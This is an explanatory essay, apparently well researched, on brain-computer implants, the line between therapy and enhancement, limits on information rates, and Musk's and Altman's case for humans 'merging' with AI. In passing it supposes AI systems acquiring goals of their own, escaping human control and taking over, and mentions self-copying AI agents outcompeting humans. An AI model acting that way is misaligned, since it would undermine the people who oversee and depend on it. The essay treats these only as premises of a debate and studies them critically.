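# Are humans who integrate their brains with technology a safety problem or a necessary adaptation?

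## What does it mean to integrate a brain with technology, and why is it disputed?

A brain-computer interface (BCI) carries signals directly between a brain and a computer. Only about a hundred people worldwide have received an implanted one in a clinical trial, according to Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026). Paralysed people have used these implants to control computers, move robotic arms and communicate. Some technologists expect artificial intelligence (AI) to overtake human intelligence, and argue that healthy people will have to join their brains to computers, or raise their abilities in some other way, to keep up. Critics reply that this would not keep anyone safe, and that people with superhuman abilities would themselves be a danger.

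Part of the dispute is about engineering and forecasts about AI. The rest is about how far healthy people should go in improving themselves, which philosophers of human enhancement were debating well before anyone founded a company to make such improvements.

### Reading, writing and the skull

Devices can read from the brain by recording its activity, or write to it by stimulating it to change that activity. *Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024), a technology assessment for Congress by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how reading works. The user imagines an action, such as moving a hand. Sensors measure the accompanying brain signals, software decodes the intended action, and a computer or robotic limb performs it. Brain signals differ from person to person, so engineers have to calibrate the system for each new user, a slow process that AI has shortened.

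Financial Express' *Neuralink unveils 'Telepathy', ‘Blindsight’* describes a product of each kind from Neuralink, the best-known company in the field. Telepathy reads the firing of neurons through 1,024 electrodes spread over 64 threads, each thinner than a hair. Chips amplify and digitise the signal, then send it wirelessly to an outside device. Blindsight writes signals to the brain, using a camera to film the scene and a processor to turn light, depth and edges into a pattern of electrical pulses. Electrodes deliver these pulses to the visual cortex, and the user sees points of light, enough of which form a coarse picture. Neuralink expects the images from the first version to look like low-resolution graphics.

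Doctors already send signals into the brain with deep brain stimulation implants, which ease the symptoms of Parkinson's disease and epilepsy, according to a brochure from UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency. People disagree about whether such a stimulator is a BCI. GAO's assessment covers only devices that let a person control something with brain signals. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* traces the disagreement to the different senses in which people use the word "interface". The wide definition, which includes stimulators, is the useful one for the argument about AI. Someone who could send commands to an AI system by thought, but still had to read or listen to its answers, would be in much the same position as someone with a very good keyboard.

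BCIs also differ in whether they are worn or implanted. Wearable ones are caps or headbands, and many pick up the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, which is called electroencephalography (EEG). They need no surgery, and people in studies used them to spell words as early as the 1980s. But bone and skin weaken the signal, so implants give faster and more precise control. Elon Musk, Neuralink's founder, said the company uses implants because it wants to record individual neurons, which scalp sensors cannot do, Scientific American reported. Implants require brain surgery, and GAO found in 2024 that the risks of surgery limited implant trials to people with severe disabilities. In November 2026 Neuralink said that the US Food and Drug Administration had let it start a pivotal trial, a later-stage study whose results could support an application to sell the device. The implant is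 still investigational, Silverman wrote in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*.

Some newer companies hope to avoid this trade-off by using ultrasound. The sound waves bounce off moving red blood cells and show the speed and direction of blood flow. Blood flow in the brain closely follows the activity of neurons, so software can try to infer that activity indirectly.

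Merging means joining a human brain and an AI system so closely that they act as one agent. Controlling a cursor by thought falls far short of this, though the two are easily confused. In *The Merge*, a LIFE magazine cover story about Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, the journalist Ashlee Vance writes of AI "fused right into his brain". The implant in the story reads signals from Arbaugh's motor cortex so that he can move a cursor, play chess and browse the web. It has changed his life, but he and the computer are not a single agent, because he gives orders and the computer carries them out.

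### Therapy and enhancement

Therapy restores abilities that a person has lost or lacks through illness, while enhancement raises the abilities of a healthy person. The US President's Council on Bioethics made roughly this distinction in 2003. *The ethics of AI-assisted warfighter enhancement research and experimentation* quotes the Council and still considers the distinction the most useful rule of thumb.

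The rule classifies uses, and a single device can be used for both treatment and enhancement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) gives the example of surgery to strengthen an ankle, which is treatment for an injured cyclist but enhancement for a healthy one who wants a competitive advantage.

Vaccines are harder to classify. Suppose that health means being able to do what people of one's own age and sex can normally do, and that therapy means restoring someone to that level. A vaccine raises the body's defences above it. *Vaccination against SARS-CoV-2* argues that an immune system can work entirely within its normal range and still fail to stop the covid virus, so the vaccine adds protection rather than repairing a fault. By that reasoning vaccination is enhancement, yet almost everyone regards it as ordinary medicine. Therapy could instead be defined as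 anything that addresses a diagnosable disease, including one the patient has not caught yet. But the classification would then depend heavily on what counts as a disease, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that it is not hard to coin a new malady to justify an intervention.

Glasses are hard to classify for a different reason. They bring poor sight up to normal, which sounds like therapy, but the Encyclopedia lists them with music lessons and fitness routines as everyday ways of enhancing human capacities. Philosophers mostly set such examples aside because they reserve "enhancement" for interventions that change the body or brain. This usage makes the classification depend heavily on where a device is, so a phone is a tool, but an implant that did exactly what the phone does would be an enhancement.

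People also disagree about the baseline for telling therapy from enhancement. *Qualitative assessment of patients’ attitudes and expectations toward BCIs* notes that a cochlear implant, which lets many deaf people understand speech, is therapy if deafness is a deficit and enhancement if it is not. A powered wheelchair can keep going at a distance where a walker would need to rest, but few people, if any, think designers should make it slow down there to avoid enhancing its user.

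Some cases are still clearly therapy or clearly enhancement. A paralysed person who regains the use of a computer, for example, is receiving therapy. But regulators can't stop enhancement by banning enhancement devices, because the same hardware will nearly always have a medical use. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* reports an example its participants raised, a BCI that lets a wounded soldier walk again and also communicate with an AI system. This overlap also gives companies that hope to sell enhancement one day a good reason to start with patients.

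Enhancements also differ in degree. The philosopher Nicholas Agar calls an enhancement moderate if it improves an ability to a level within or close to what is currently possible for human beings, and radical if the level greatly exceeds that, according to a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review that quotes his book *Truly Human Enhancement*. Because the comparison is with the species, a treatment that gave someone of average memory the recall of a memory champion would be moderate, even though it would make an enormous difference to that person. An implant that let its owner see radar, which Financial Express mentions as a distant possibility for Blindsight, would be radical. Agar accepts some moderate enhancement and rejects the radical kind, but admits that the border between them is vague. *Weak transhumanism* replies that a series of moderate steps could add up to radical enhancement.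 If so, a society that allowed only moderate enhancement might need to keep asking where those steps were leading.

### What the advocates of merging are worried about

The case for merging starts from a forecast about superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has written that humanity is close to building it. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes that line in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, then attacks Altman's optimism about what follows. AI is already capable enough that The Nation (2026) links its arrival to a cascade of layoffs.

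A superintelligence would be less alarming if people could rely on it to pursue the right goals. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend. The problem arises because developers train these systems towards a target instead of writing out each step, and a system can reach the target in a way nobody foresaw or wanted. The more capable the system, the more harm such a mistake could do.

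Musk founded Neuralink in 2016 with this danger in mind. At a presentation in San Francisco three years later, he said its purpose was to cure important brain diseases and "ultimately to secure humanity's future as a civilization relative to AI", according to Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* (2019). He had earlier described the final goal as a long-term "symbiosis" with AI. Axios' *Elon Musk*, which covers a television interview, gives the bluntest version of the claim, that humans must merge with machines to overcome an existential threat. In this plan, the medical work is a step toward merging with AI. Musk wanted the device to be available eventually to anyone, through a procedure about as minor as laser eye surgery. Kenneth Shepard, a BCI researcher at Columbia University, told Axios that implants in healthy people were unlikely in the near future because regulators want the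 benefits to far outweigh the risks of surgery. Neuralink's current mission statement is milder and does not mention AI. The company says it wants to restore autonomy to people with unmet medical needs today and to "unlock human potential tomorrow".

Altman made a related argument in the 2017 essay *The Merge*, which gave the idea its usual name. He argued that unless humanity destroys itself first, it will develop superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces. If two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, he expected them to come into conflict. He therefore preferred "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else", and called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". In the alternative he described, humans serve as the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade out.

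The weak point of Altman's essay is its step from conflict to teamwork. In *We're not in the merge*, a reply to the essay, Hudson (2017) points out that it assumes the machines will want to bring us with them. Altman also defines merging very loosely. It could mean putting electrodes in the brain or everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot, and he thought it had already begun with phones and social media feeds. Such a loose definition makes it easy to show that merging is under way but hard to see how it would protect anybody, since a person who cannot put down a phone has not gained any say over the systems behind it.

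Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded to pursue his idea, raised $252 million in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026). OpenAI was among the investors. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says that Altman takes part "in a personal capacity", but he also runs OpenAI, which puts him on both sides of the deal. The founders told Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* that their first line of research combines ultrasound with proteins that would attach to neurons and make their activity easier to detect. Ultrasound can reach many centimetres into the brain, while today's electrodes reach a few millimetres. The founders would not say how the proteins would get there, though gene therapy is the likely route, and most of the technology does not yet exist in a form usable in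 a medical device. They will start with patients, but in the long run they want something that as many people as possible can use. One founder, Sumner Norman, holds that "restoration and augmentation live on a continuum".

Merge Labs and its backers hardly mention survival when they describe the project. In its announcement, OpenAI writes of a "natural, human-centered way for anyone to seamlessly interact with AI", and gives the lab's mission as bridging biological and artificial intelligence to "maximize human ability, agency, and experience". Alex Blania, another co-founder, told Core Memory that such a device matters as much as human-level AI because it makes the technology meaningful to people. These may be good reasons to want the product, but a person could accept all of them and still think humanity would get along perfectly well without it.

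### Two claims to test

"Necessary adaptation" implies that people will lose control of their future to AI, or die out, if they do not enhance themselves. This is true only if the threat is real, enhancement reduces it, and nothing easier would work as well. People tend to argue for the first condition and assume the other two. For example, Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* says it is hard to imagine how humans will keep their collective grasp on the world without new technologies, including a faster fusion of man and machine. Such technologies may be necessary, but difficulty in imagining an alternative is weak evidence that none exists.

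To call people who enhance themselves a "safety problem" is to claim that they endanger everyone else. They might use their abilities to take power, come to want things that other humans would hate, or answer to whoever controls the device in their heads. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu hold a version of this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they fear that people who become cleverer but no kinder will do more harm, and they conclude that the survival of the species depends on moral enhancement, meaning biomedical changes that make people more fair and empathetic. They therefore think cognitive enhancement is dangerous on its own and moral enhancement is necessary. Neither claim depends on why a particular person wants an implant, which may have more to do with competing with other people than with AI.

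The claims could both be true or both be false. They would both be false if developers solved alignment by other means and implants never gave a healthy person much more than a phone does. If enhancement were the only way to keep control of AI but also gave a few people the means to dominate the rest, both would be true. Even Agar, who thinks radical enhancement threatens a person's identity so much that it is irrational for nearly everyone, allows for something like this in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, where he grants that it can be right to throw yourself from an out-of-control car if it is speeding towards a cliff.

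## Can a brain implant make a healthy person more capable?

Brain implants can help people keep up with AI only if they give healthy people new abilities. Nearly all the evidence so far comes from patients who have lost the use of their hands or voice. Their results show how well an implant can replace a lost ability, but provide much less evidence of what it would add to a healthy person's abilities.

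### How an implant moves a cursor

When a person tries to move a hand, neurons in the motor cortex, the strip of brain that controls movement, fire in a pattern that depends on the direction and speed of the attempted movement. They do so even when a spinal injury stops the command from reaching the muscles. Neuralink's surgical robot inserts electrodes about 4 millimetres deep into the hand area of the motor cortex, according to Infostart's *Csodát tett Elon Musk agychipje a lebénult sportolónál* (2026). The operation took almost five hours for one patient in Britain. Each electrode picks up the voltage spikes of nearby neurons.

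The implant continuously sends a record of these spikes to a computer, where software infers which movement the patient is attempting. The software learns to do this during calibration, when the patient watches a cursor travel towards a target and tries to move along with it. This provides many examples of firing patterns paired with attempted movements. Suppose one neuron fires 40 times a second when the patient tries to move right and 10 times when the patient tries to move left. A rate of 35 is then evidence that the patient is trying to move right. Any single neuron is noisy, so the software combines the evidence from all the recorded neurons, giving more weight to the reliable ones, to set the cursor's speed and direction. It repeats the calculation many times a second. Another attempted movement, such as pressing a finger down, can serve as the click. The patient corrects mistakes by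 watching the screen, as anyone does with a mouse.

Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first patient, found that thinking too hard about moving the cursor left did not work, while a more relaxed intention did. The AI specialist Maaike Harmsen recounted this in a Dutch podcast, according to Magyar Hírlap's *Ő volt az első akinek beültették Elon Musk első agychipjét* (2026). Moving the cursor this way sounds much like using a hand. The software decodes the attempted movement but not the reasons for it, so a chess player with this implant still has to work out what move to make.

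### What patients have achieved

Neuralink scores cursor control in bits per second, which rises with both speed and accuracy. Arbaugh scored 4.6 in the first research session, a record for a BCI at the time, and later 8.0, according to Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024). The company's engineers score about 10 with an ordinary mouse. In the weeks after surgery, some of the electrode threads pulled out of Arbaugh's brain, and the score dropped to about 2. Neuralink recovered the loss by changing its software to make the recording more sensitive to the combined activity of groups of neurons and to translate signals into movement better. By July 2024 Arbaugh had reached 9.51 with only about 15% of the electrodes active, according to the fan site ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*.

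These were large gains over earlier devices. Three patients in a 2017 Stanford study had reached between 1.4 and 3.7 bits per second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Neuralink's second patient started moving a cursor in less than five minutes.

Neuralink's implant has let some patients match the speed of an able-bodied person using a mouse, which is remarkable for people who cannot move but doesn't show that an implant would make a healthy person more capable. By January 2026 the company had 21 trial participants, up from 12 the previous September. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that several had passed the 8 to 10 bits per second that Neuralink gives as normal for an able-bodied mouse user, and that one exceeded 10 within a week. Another participant, a medical student, uses the implant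 for up to 17 hours a day to study. Tech Digest's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Hits 21 Patients as Brain Implant Trials Scale Up* reports that the company said it had seen no serious adverse events related to the device. Musk predicted in 2024 that Neuralink would beat the record by orders of magnitude in the coming years, but the best score in the January 2026 update is a little over twice Arbaugh's first score.

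Neuralink already had more than 30 participants when it announced, on 25 November 2026, a pivotal trial allowed by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) says the trial will test whether patients can control digital devices well enough to live more independently, and whether the implant stays safe and reliable. The patients have amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles. They must have a reliable caregiver and little or no use of their hands, and should expect to take part for about 24 months, according to unwire.hk's *Neuralink 腦機試驗獲批 首評估「漸凍症」患者長用操控電腦* (2026). The FDA could take 12 to 18 months after Neuralink applies to decide whether it may sell the device. If Neuralink waits for the trial's participants to finish, US sales to patients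 are unlikely to start before the end of 2029, and healthy people would not be able to buy the device at that point.

China's regulator approved NEO, a brain implant from the Shanghai company Neuracle, on 13 March 2026, and a surgical team in Shanghai first implanted it commercially on 13 July, according to *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* (2026). NEO has only eight electrodes, which rest outside the dura, the tough membrane around the brain, and pick up signals when a paralysed patient imagines moving a hand. An air-powered glove then closes the patient's hand. One of the surgeons said in Qubit's *Kína engedélyezte a világ első, bénulás kezelésére alkalmas agyi implantátum klinikai használatát* (2026) that all 32 people who had received NEO by March could grasp objects with the glove, which they could not do before. A device that sends little more than "grasp" and "let go" can change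 a patient's life, so an implant's medical success is little evidence of how much information it carries.

Another Chinese implant, Beinao-1, helped a man with a spinal injury walk with braces and crutches. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reported that the implant read his attempts to lift his legs and used them to control a stimulator on his spinal cord and a robotic leg frame. He trained for months, and the hospital has since reclassified his injury from complete to incomplete.

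### Typing and speech

Some groups decode language instead of cursor movements. In *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (2026), Jude and colleagues asked two paralysed people to try to type on an ordinary keyboard. An AI model predicted the letter for each attempted finger movement, and a language model corrected the sentence. The faster participant typed 22 words per minute with 1.6% of words wrong, after as few as 30 practice sentences. Neuralink reports up to 40 words per minute from a similar method.

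Speech decoders read activity in the brain areas that control the mouth and throat. In 2023, one turned attempted speech into text at 62 words per minute. In *An instantaneous voice-synthesis neuroprosthesis* (2025), Wairagkar and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, turned the attempted speech of a man with ALS into sound within about a fortieth of a second. Listeners understood almost 60% of the words, compared with 4% of his unaided speech. The short delay also let him change his intonation and sing simple melodies. Beinao-1 has let patients with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, produce nearly 100 common Chinese words, according to Xinhua. Neuralink's speech trial aims for 140 words per minute, which is roughly the pace at which healthy people already talk.

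### Writing to the brain is cruder than reading from it

An electrode that stimulates the brain activates many nearby neurons at once, regardless of what each was doing. Blindsight's first images are coarse, but Musk hopes it will eventually give blind people "perhaps superhuman vision", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Neuralink 'Jesus-Level Technology'*.

Artificial vision gives reason for caution. Surgeons have put electrodes in the eyes of blind people for decades, yet *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reported that every recipient was still legally blind. A newer retinal chip, PRIMA, did better. In a trial published in 2025, most patients could read more letters on an eye chart than before, but the chip restored only part of the central vision they had lost to macular degeneration.

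Writing signals into the brain can also help with movement. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, a paper on how much people would gain from bigger interfaces, Jiang (2026) notes that electrical pulses that give users a sense of touch have improved their control of robotic arms. But Jiang doubts that a device could install a whole skill. Copying a pianist's brain activity into someone else would give that person signals fitted to the pianist's hands, muscles and habits of correcting mistakes. People learn to balance on a bicycle by wobbling and recovering, which trains the body along with the brain. Stimulation might speed up such learning without replacing it. Jiang leaves open whether a device could write facts into memory, which matters more to people who hope to become cleverer.

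Evidence that stimulation can improve a healthy mind is modest and comes from devices worn outside the skull. Marcello Ienca, a professor of AI ethics and neuroscience in Munich, points to studies in which these devices slightly improved concentration and memory, according to Mint's *From Musk to Meta*.

### Has any healthy person had one?

No public report describes a healthy person receiving a brain implant as an enhancement. China approved NEO for people with paralysis, and the published Chinese trials have also treated patients. The FDA's permissions for Neuralink cover only research on people with severe neurological conditions. IBTimes UK reported in May 2026 that Neuralink's president, DJ Seo, wants to put the chip in an "otherwise healthy person" by 2030.

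At least one healthy person has had electrodes implanted in his brain, though not to become more capable. In 2014 Phil Kennedy, an American neurologist who had built early BCIs for paralysed patients, paid a surgeon in Belize to operate on him. Kennedy wanted brain recordings of a healthy person speaking so that he could improve speech decoders. The surgery left him unable to speak for a time and did not make him more capable, and the implant came out within months.

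So nobody has tested an implant on the healthy people whom advocates of merging have in mind. Their case has to rest on an argument about what a faster link between brain and computer would do. To assess that argument, it helps to know how engineers measure such a link.

### What a bit per second measures

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The information transfer rate is the number of bits per second that a person can usefully send through an interface. The BCI researcher Jonathan Wolpaw and colleagues gave the field its usual formula for the bits in one selection:

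B = log₂ N + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P)/(N − 1)]

Here N is the number of options, and P is the probability that the system selects the one the user meant. The first term is the information in a perfect selection, and the other two are negative and reduce the total to account for errors. The formula assumes that all options are equally likely and that a mistake is equally likely to be any of the wrong ones.

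For a screen with 32 keys and a system that is right 95% of the time, the first term is log₂ 32, or 5 bits. The second is 0.95 × log₂ 0.95, or about −0.07, and the third is 0.05 × log₂(0.05/31), or about −0.46. The total is about 4.5 bits per selection, so a user who makes two selections a second sends about 9 bits per second.

Doubling the number of keys from 32 to 64 at the same accuracy would add slightly less than one bit per selection, while doubling the selection speed would double the bit rate. A system that guessed at random among 32 keys would be right one time in 32, and the formula would give it a bit rate of zero.

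Neuralink uses a task in which the user clicks on highlighted squares in a grid. Researchers usually score grid tasks more simply, by subtracting wrong selections from right ones and multiplying by the bits per target. At 95% accuracy this gives almost the same result as Wolpaw's formula, but at 50% it gives zero, while Wolpaw's formula gives about 1.5 bits per selection on the 32-key screen. Both methods treat every target as equally likely, which suits a grid but not a language. Each letter of English carries only about one bit, because a reader who has seen the start of a sentence can often guess what comes next. At five letters per word, 40 words per minute is about 3.3 bits per second. If the same typing were scored as though 30 keys were all equally likely, it would come to about 16 bits per second.

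Paradromics, a competitor of Neuralink, reports in *Think Fast* a rate of over 200 bits per second, measured in sheep. Researchers played sequences of tones to the sheep while an implant recorded from the part of the brain that processes sound, and software guessed which tones had been played. The figure is the mutual information between the tones and the guesses, meaning how much the guesses reduce uncertainty about the tones. This is a fair test of how much the hardware can pick up, and Paradromics accepts that it cannot replace tests with users. But the sheep were only listening, while a person using a BCI has to decide what to send.

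| Result | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Neuralink cursor, best in Tesla North | Over 10 bits per second | Targets a patient selects on a grid |
| Neuralink typing, in Tesla North | 40 words per minute, about 3.3 bits per second | Words from imagined finger movements |
| Typing implant, in Jude and colleagues | 22 words per minute, about 1.8 bits per second | Words from attempted finger movements |
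| Sheep implant, in Paradromics | Over 200 bits per second | Tones identified from brain activity |
| Skilled typist, in Zheng and Meister | 120 words per minute, 10 bits per second | Words typed by hand |

Paradromics says its rate is 10 to 20 times what Neuralink has demonstrated in patients. The two companies measured different things, so the ratio does not mean that a person with a Paradromics implant could communicate 10 or 20 times as fast. Surgeons at the University of Michigan have since implanted the device in a woman who has difficulty speaking, according to Medical Design & Development's *Neuralink Rival Paradromics Completes First Human Brain Implant*. Her trial should provide a measurement that helps show how fast a person can communicate with it.

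### The ten-bit limit

Musk argues for a faster link on the grounds that people think faster than they can type. "You just can't communicate through your fingers. It's just too slow", he said of Neuralink's purpose. Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, call this belief the Musk illusion. They collected measurements of how fast people take in information and act on it, spanning most of a century, and found that the rates cluster around 10 bits per second.

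Their starting example is the skilled typist in the table. Meister told The Transmitter that such a person could produce on the order of 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and a choice among 1,000 strings is about 10 bits. The typist slows down sharply when copying random letters. The fingers can move faster than that, so something else limits their speed.

Blindfolded Rubik's cube contests separate thinking from movement more cleanly. A competitor studies the scrambled cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. In one recent record, the inspection took about 5.5 seconds and turning the faces took a similar time. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the competitor took in about 65 bits at roughly 12 bits per second. If the fingers were the bottleneck, inspection should have been far quicker than turning. Memory champions who study binary digits or shuffled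 packs of cards take in between 5 and 18 bits per second, and a professional player of the video game StarCraft acts at about 10 bits per second.

The senses take in information far faster than people can act on it. Each of the 6 million colour-detecting cells in an eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the whole eye can transmit about 1.6 billion. The brain keeps only about one bit in 100 million for use in behaviour. Zheng and Meister conclude that a Neuralink implant would let Musk communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and that a telephone would serve him as well.

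The estimate of 10 bits per second is less certain than it looks. The paper's own table puts speech at 39 bits per second, reading at 28 to 45 and recognising objects at 30 to 50. Part of the variation comes from how researchers count. The speech figure accounts for how well one syllable predicts the next, but a listener who follows the whole conversation can predict much more than that, which lowers the estimate. Still, a limit of 50 bits per second would be nearly as bad for Musk's argument as a limit of 10, because a person who needs a faster channel than typing can already talk.

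Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objects that the estimate leaves out most of what a brain does. Standing, walking and recovering from a trip all depend on signals that never reach awareness, and counting them would produce "a vastly higher bit rate", he said in a news report excerpted by New Savanna (2024). He and J. Andrew Pruszynski later published the objection as *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025). In a rough calculation, Paradromics found that describing a person's posture by 14 groups of joints, with 10 positions each and 10 readings a second, takes about 465 bits per second. The calculation treats every reading as unpredictable, but an arm that is halfway up will probably be slightly higher a tenth of a second later, so the true figure is lower, though still above 10 bits per second.

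Access to unconscious control signals matters most for machines with bodies. An implant that picked up these signals might let someone operate a robot with many joints as fluently as their own arm, which they could never do by making ten deliberate choices a second. It would not help them understand a proof faster. Sauerbrei himself called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, and reasoning about what an AI system is doing is a conscious task.

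A harder objection to Zheng and Meister is that they measure thinking only through behaviour. Even the cube solver has to memorise the arrangement and then act on it. Somebody might have ideas much faster than they can report or use them, and no experiment on typing or card memory would detect this. Jiang accepts the objection and says that how much thinking goes undetected in this way, if any, is still an empirical question.

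### Why more electrodes give diminishing returns

Jiang separates three meanings of bandwidth: how much brain activity a device can record or stimulate, how many brain states software can tell apart, and how fast a person can form something they want to say and confirm that they mean it. Engineers can increase the number of electrodes a thousandfold, which may make the software much more accurate but let the person express themselves only slightly faster.

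Arbaugh's results are consistent with this. Most of the electrodes stopped working, but after some software adjustments the score was higher than before. About 150 electrodes were enough to match a computer mouse. A paralysed patient would still benefit from more, because a richer recording can restore more of the hand's function, making control more reliable and extending it from moving a cursor to setting the force and shape of a grip. Past a certain point, the device can go no faster than its user can decide what to do.

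Predictive software could raise the rate somewhat by finishing the user's sentences, as phones do. But a decoder that reached deeper into the brain would also pick up words the user had read, considered or decided against. Jiang argues that the user would have to approve the output, which takes time. A system that skipped this step would be faster only because it didn't check what the user meant to say.

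A healthy user might gain a little in reaction time. Harmsen says that Arbaugh reacts at lightning speed in shooting games because the signal goes straight from brain to cursor without waiting for the hand. That is plausible, since nerves and muscles take some hundredths of a second to carry out a command, but the electronics also add delay. According to *China's implantable BCI tech helps quadriplegic patients return to work* (Liu and Zhang, 2026), the Chinese company StairMed reports a delay of under 50 milliseconds in its patients, which could cancel much of the gain. A gamer or a fighter pilot might pay for whatever remained. It would not help someone follow the work of an AI system that reads a thousand pages in the time a person reads one.

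### Bostrom's case against the cable, and the best reply

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the broader argument ten years before Zheng and Meister. In chapter 2 of *Superintelligence* (2014), he finds brain-computer interfaces an unpromising route to superintelligence, partly because of the surgical risks but mainly because a healthy person would gain so little. An ordinary computer already provides most of the benefits people imagine, such as perfect recall and instant arithmetic. He estimates that the eye already sends the brain about 10 million bits per second, and a large area of cortex evolved to interpret that data. Bringing in data faster would do little to increase how fast people think and learn unless the parts of the brain that interpret it also improved.

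Bostrom also considers a more ambitious implant, which would bypass language and pass thoughts directly between a brain and a computer, or between two brains. Computers can exchange files because they share formats, but each person's brain develops its own patterns of activity for a concept such as "justice" or "Tuesday". A device that translated between brains would have to interpret those patterns, and Bostrom suspects that building it would be as hard as building human-level AI. AI has advanced so much since 2014 that this comparison is now much less discouraging. But if Bostrom is right, the translator would arrive at about the same time as the machines it was supposed to help people match.

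Perhaps the brain could do the translating. An infant learns to interpret signals from the eyes without anyone programming it, and a brain with a permanent implant might learn to use a new stream of data the same way. Mint reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's effort to build superintelligence, wants to delay having children until devices like Neuralink's can take advantage of their developing brains. Bostrom objects that if a brain can learn to read arbitrary patterns, engineers could show it the patterns on a screen or play them as sounds, without surgery.

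The best reply to these objections is that an implant might improve thinking itself, rather than only carry data to and from the brain. Zheng and Meister say a shortage of neurons cannot explain the ten-bit limit, since a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about that much. They attribute much of the limit to the brain's habit of following one line of thought at a time, as even chess grandmasters do when they examine candidate moves. The two researchers suggest that the habit goes back to early animals, which used their brains to steer a single body towards food. If the limit comes from how the brain organises its work, a device that changed that organisation could lift it. Meister told Scientific American that the gap between the senses and behaviour would be much smaller if people could think 1,000 thoughts in parallel, but that almost nothing is known about why they cannot. The neuroscientist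 Anthony Zador suspects that neural engineering may never overcome the limit.

Memory implants are a more practical version of the reply, because an implant could help the brain store what it had just learnt without a fast link to anything. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues tried this with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a region essential for forming memories. They recorded the neural firing that accompanied correct answers in a memory test, then stimulated the same region with a pattern based on that firing. The patients' recall improved by about a third. Epilepsy often damages memory, so the stimulation may have made up for a fault that a healthy brain does not have. Still, Bostrom's argument about cables does not apply to memory implants, and they are the most promising lead for anyone who wants implants to make people more capable.

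The reply is weaker when the extra thinking happens outside the head. An implant that ran a thousand lines of thought on a computer and passed on the useful results would resemble an AI assistant, which people can already consult through a screen. To test whether the implant helped, researchers would have to give the same assistant to healthy people with implants and healthy people with keyboards, and see which group solved harder problems. Neuralink's comparisons of its implant with a computer mouse measure only how quickly people can click on squares.

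## Would joining with AI systems help humans survive them?

Even if engineers overcame these limits and built a fast, safe link between a healthy brain and an AI system, the link would protect its user only if it kept the AI working for the user and the pair could compete with other AI systems. Advocates of merging expect both, reasoning that if the AI is part of the user, its success is also the user's.

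### The argument for merging

The fullest account of Musk's version is *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, a 2017 essay on the blog Wait But Why by Tim Urban, who interviewed Musk for it. Urban describes the mind in layers, with the limbic system producing urges such as hunger and fear and the cortex doing most of the reasoning. Musk wants an implant to connect them to an AI system that would act as a third, or "tertiary", layer. People experience hunger as their own, even though their limbic system produces it. Musk expects that users would likewise feel they had solved a problem themselves when the AI solved it, and that disagreeing with the AI would feel like an inner conflict.

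Musk thinks that whether joining with AI would help humans survive it depends on the speed of the link. Over a slow link, a person only uses the AI, which remains separate and might act against people. He still cites AI as a reason for the implants. Olson reports in *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price* (2026) that Musk tied this year's increase in implant production to helping humans keep pace with superintelligent systems.

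The entrepreneur Trent McConaghy proposed a way to get there in *Trent McConaghy on AI & Brain-Computer Interface Accelerationism (bci/acc)*, an early 2024 interview on The Jim Rutt Show. He would start with a machine part much weaker than the brain, perhaps a tenth as powerful, so that the person could easily control it. AI developers already train their systems on people's ratings of the systems' answers. McConaghy's implant would do this continuously for a single user, with the ratings coming from the brain. As the link got faster, the machine part would grow until it was a thousand times as powerful as the brain. By then, he hopes, the two would have so much shared history that the machine part would be the person. When the body was dying, the person could disconnect from it and carry on as the machine part.

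Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI systems will become far more intelligent than unaided humans, and nobody will manage to prevent it.
2. Unaided humans could not control such systems if the systems had goals of their own.
3. A fast enough link would turn a person and an AI system into one agent with the person's goals.
4. Such agents could compete with AI systems that have no human part.
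5. If enough people merged, they could stop rogue AI systems, and one another, from taking over.

Humans should therefore merge before other AI systems get too far ahead.

Many people who doubt that merging with AI would work share the fear behind the idea. *BCIs and the ecosystem of modular minds* describes an economic version of that fear, in which AI agents that copy and modify themselves evolve to fill one niche after another, while humans, who take decades to raise a new generation, cannot compete. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, the blogger niplav also assumes that AI could be catastrophic, but finds problems with the rest of the argument for merging.

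### Is merging more than faster typing?

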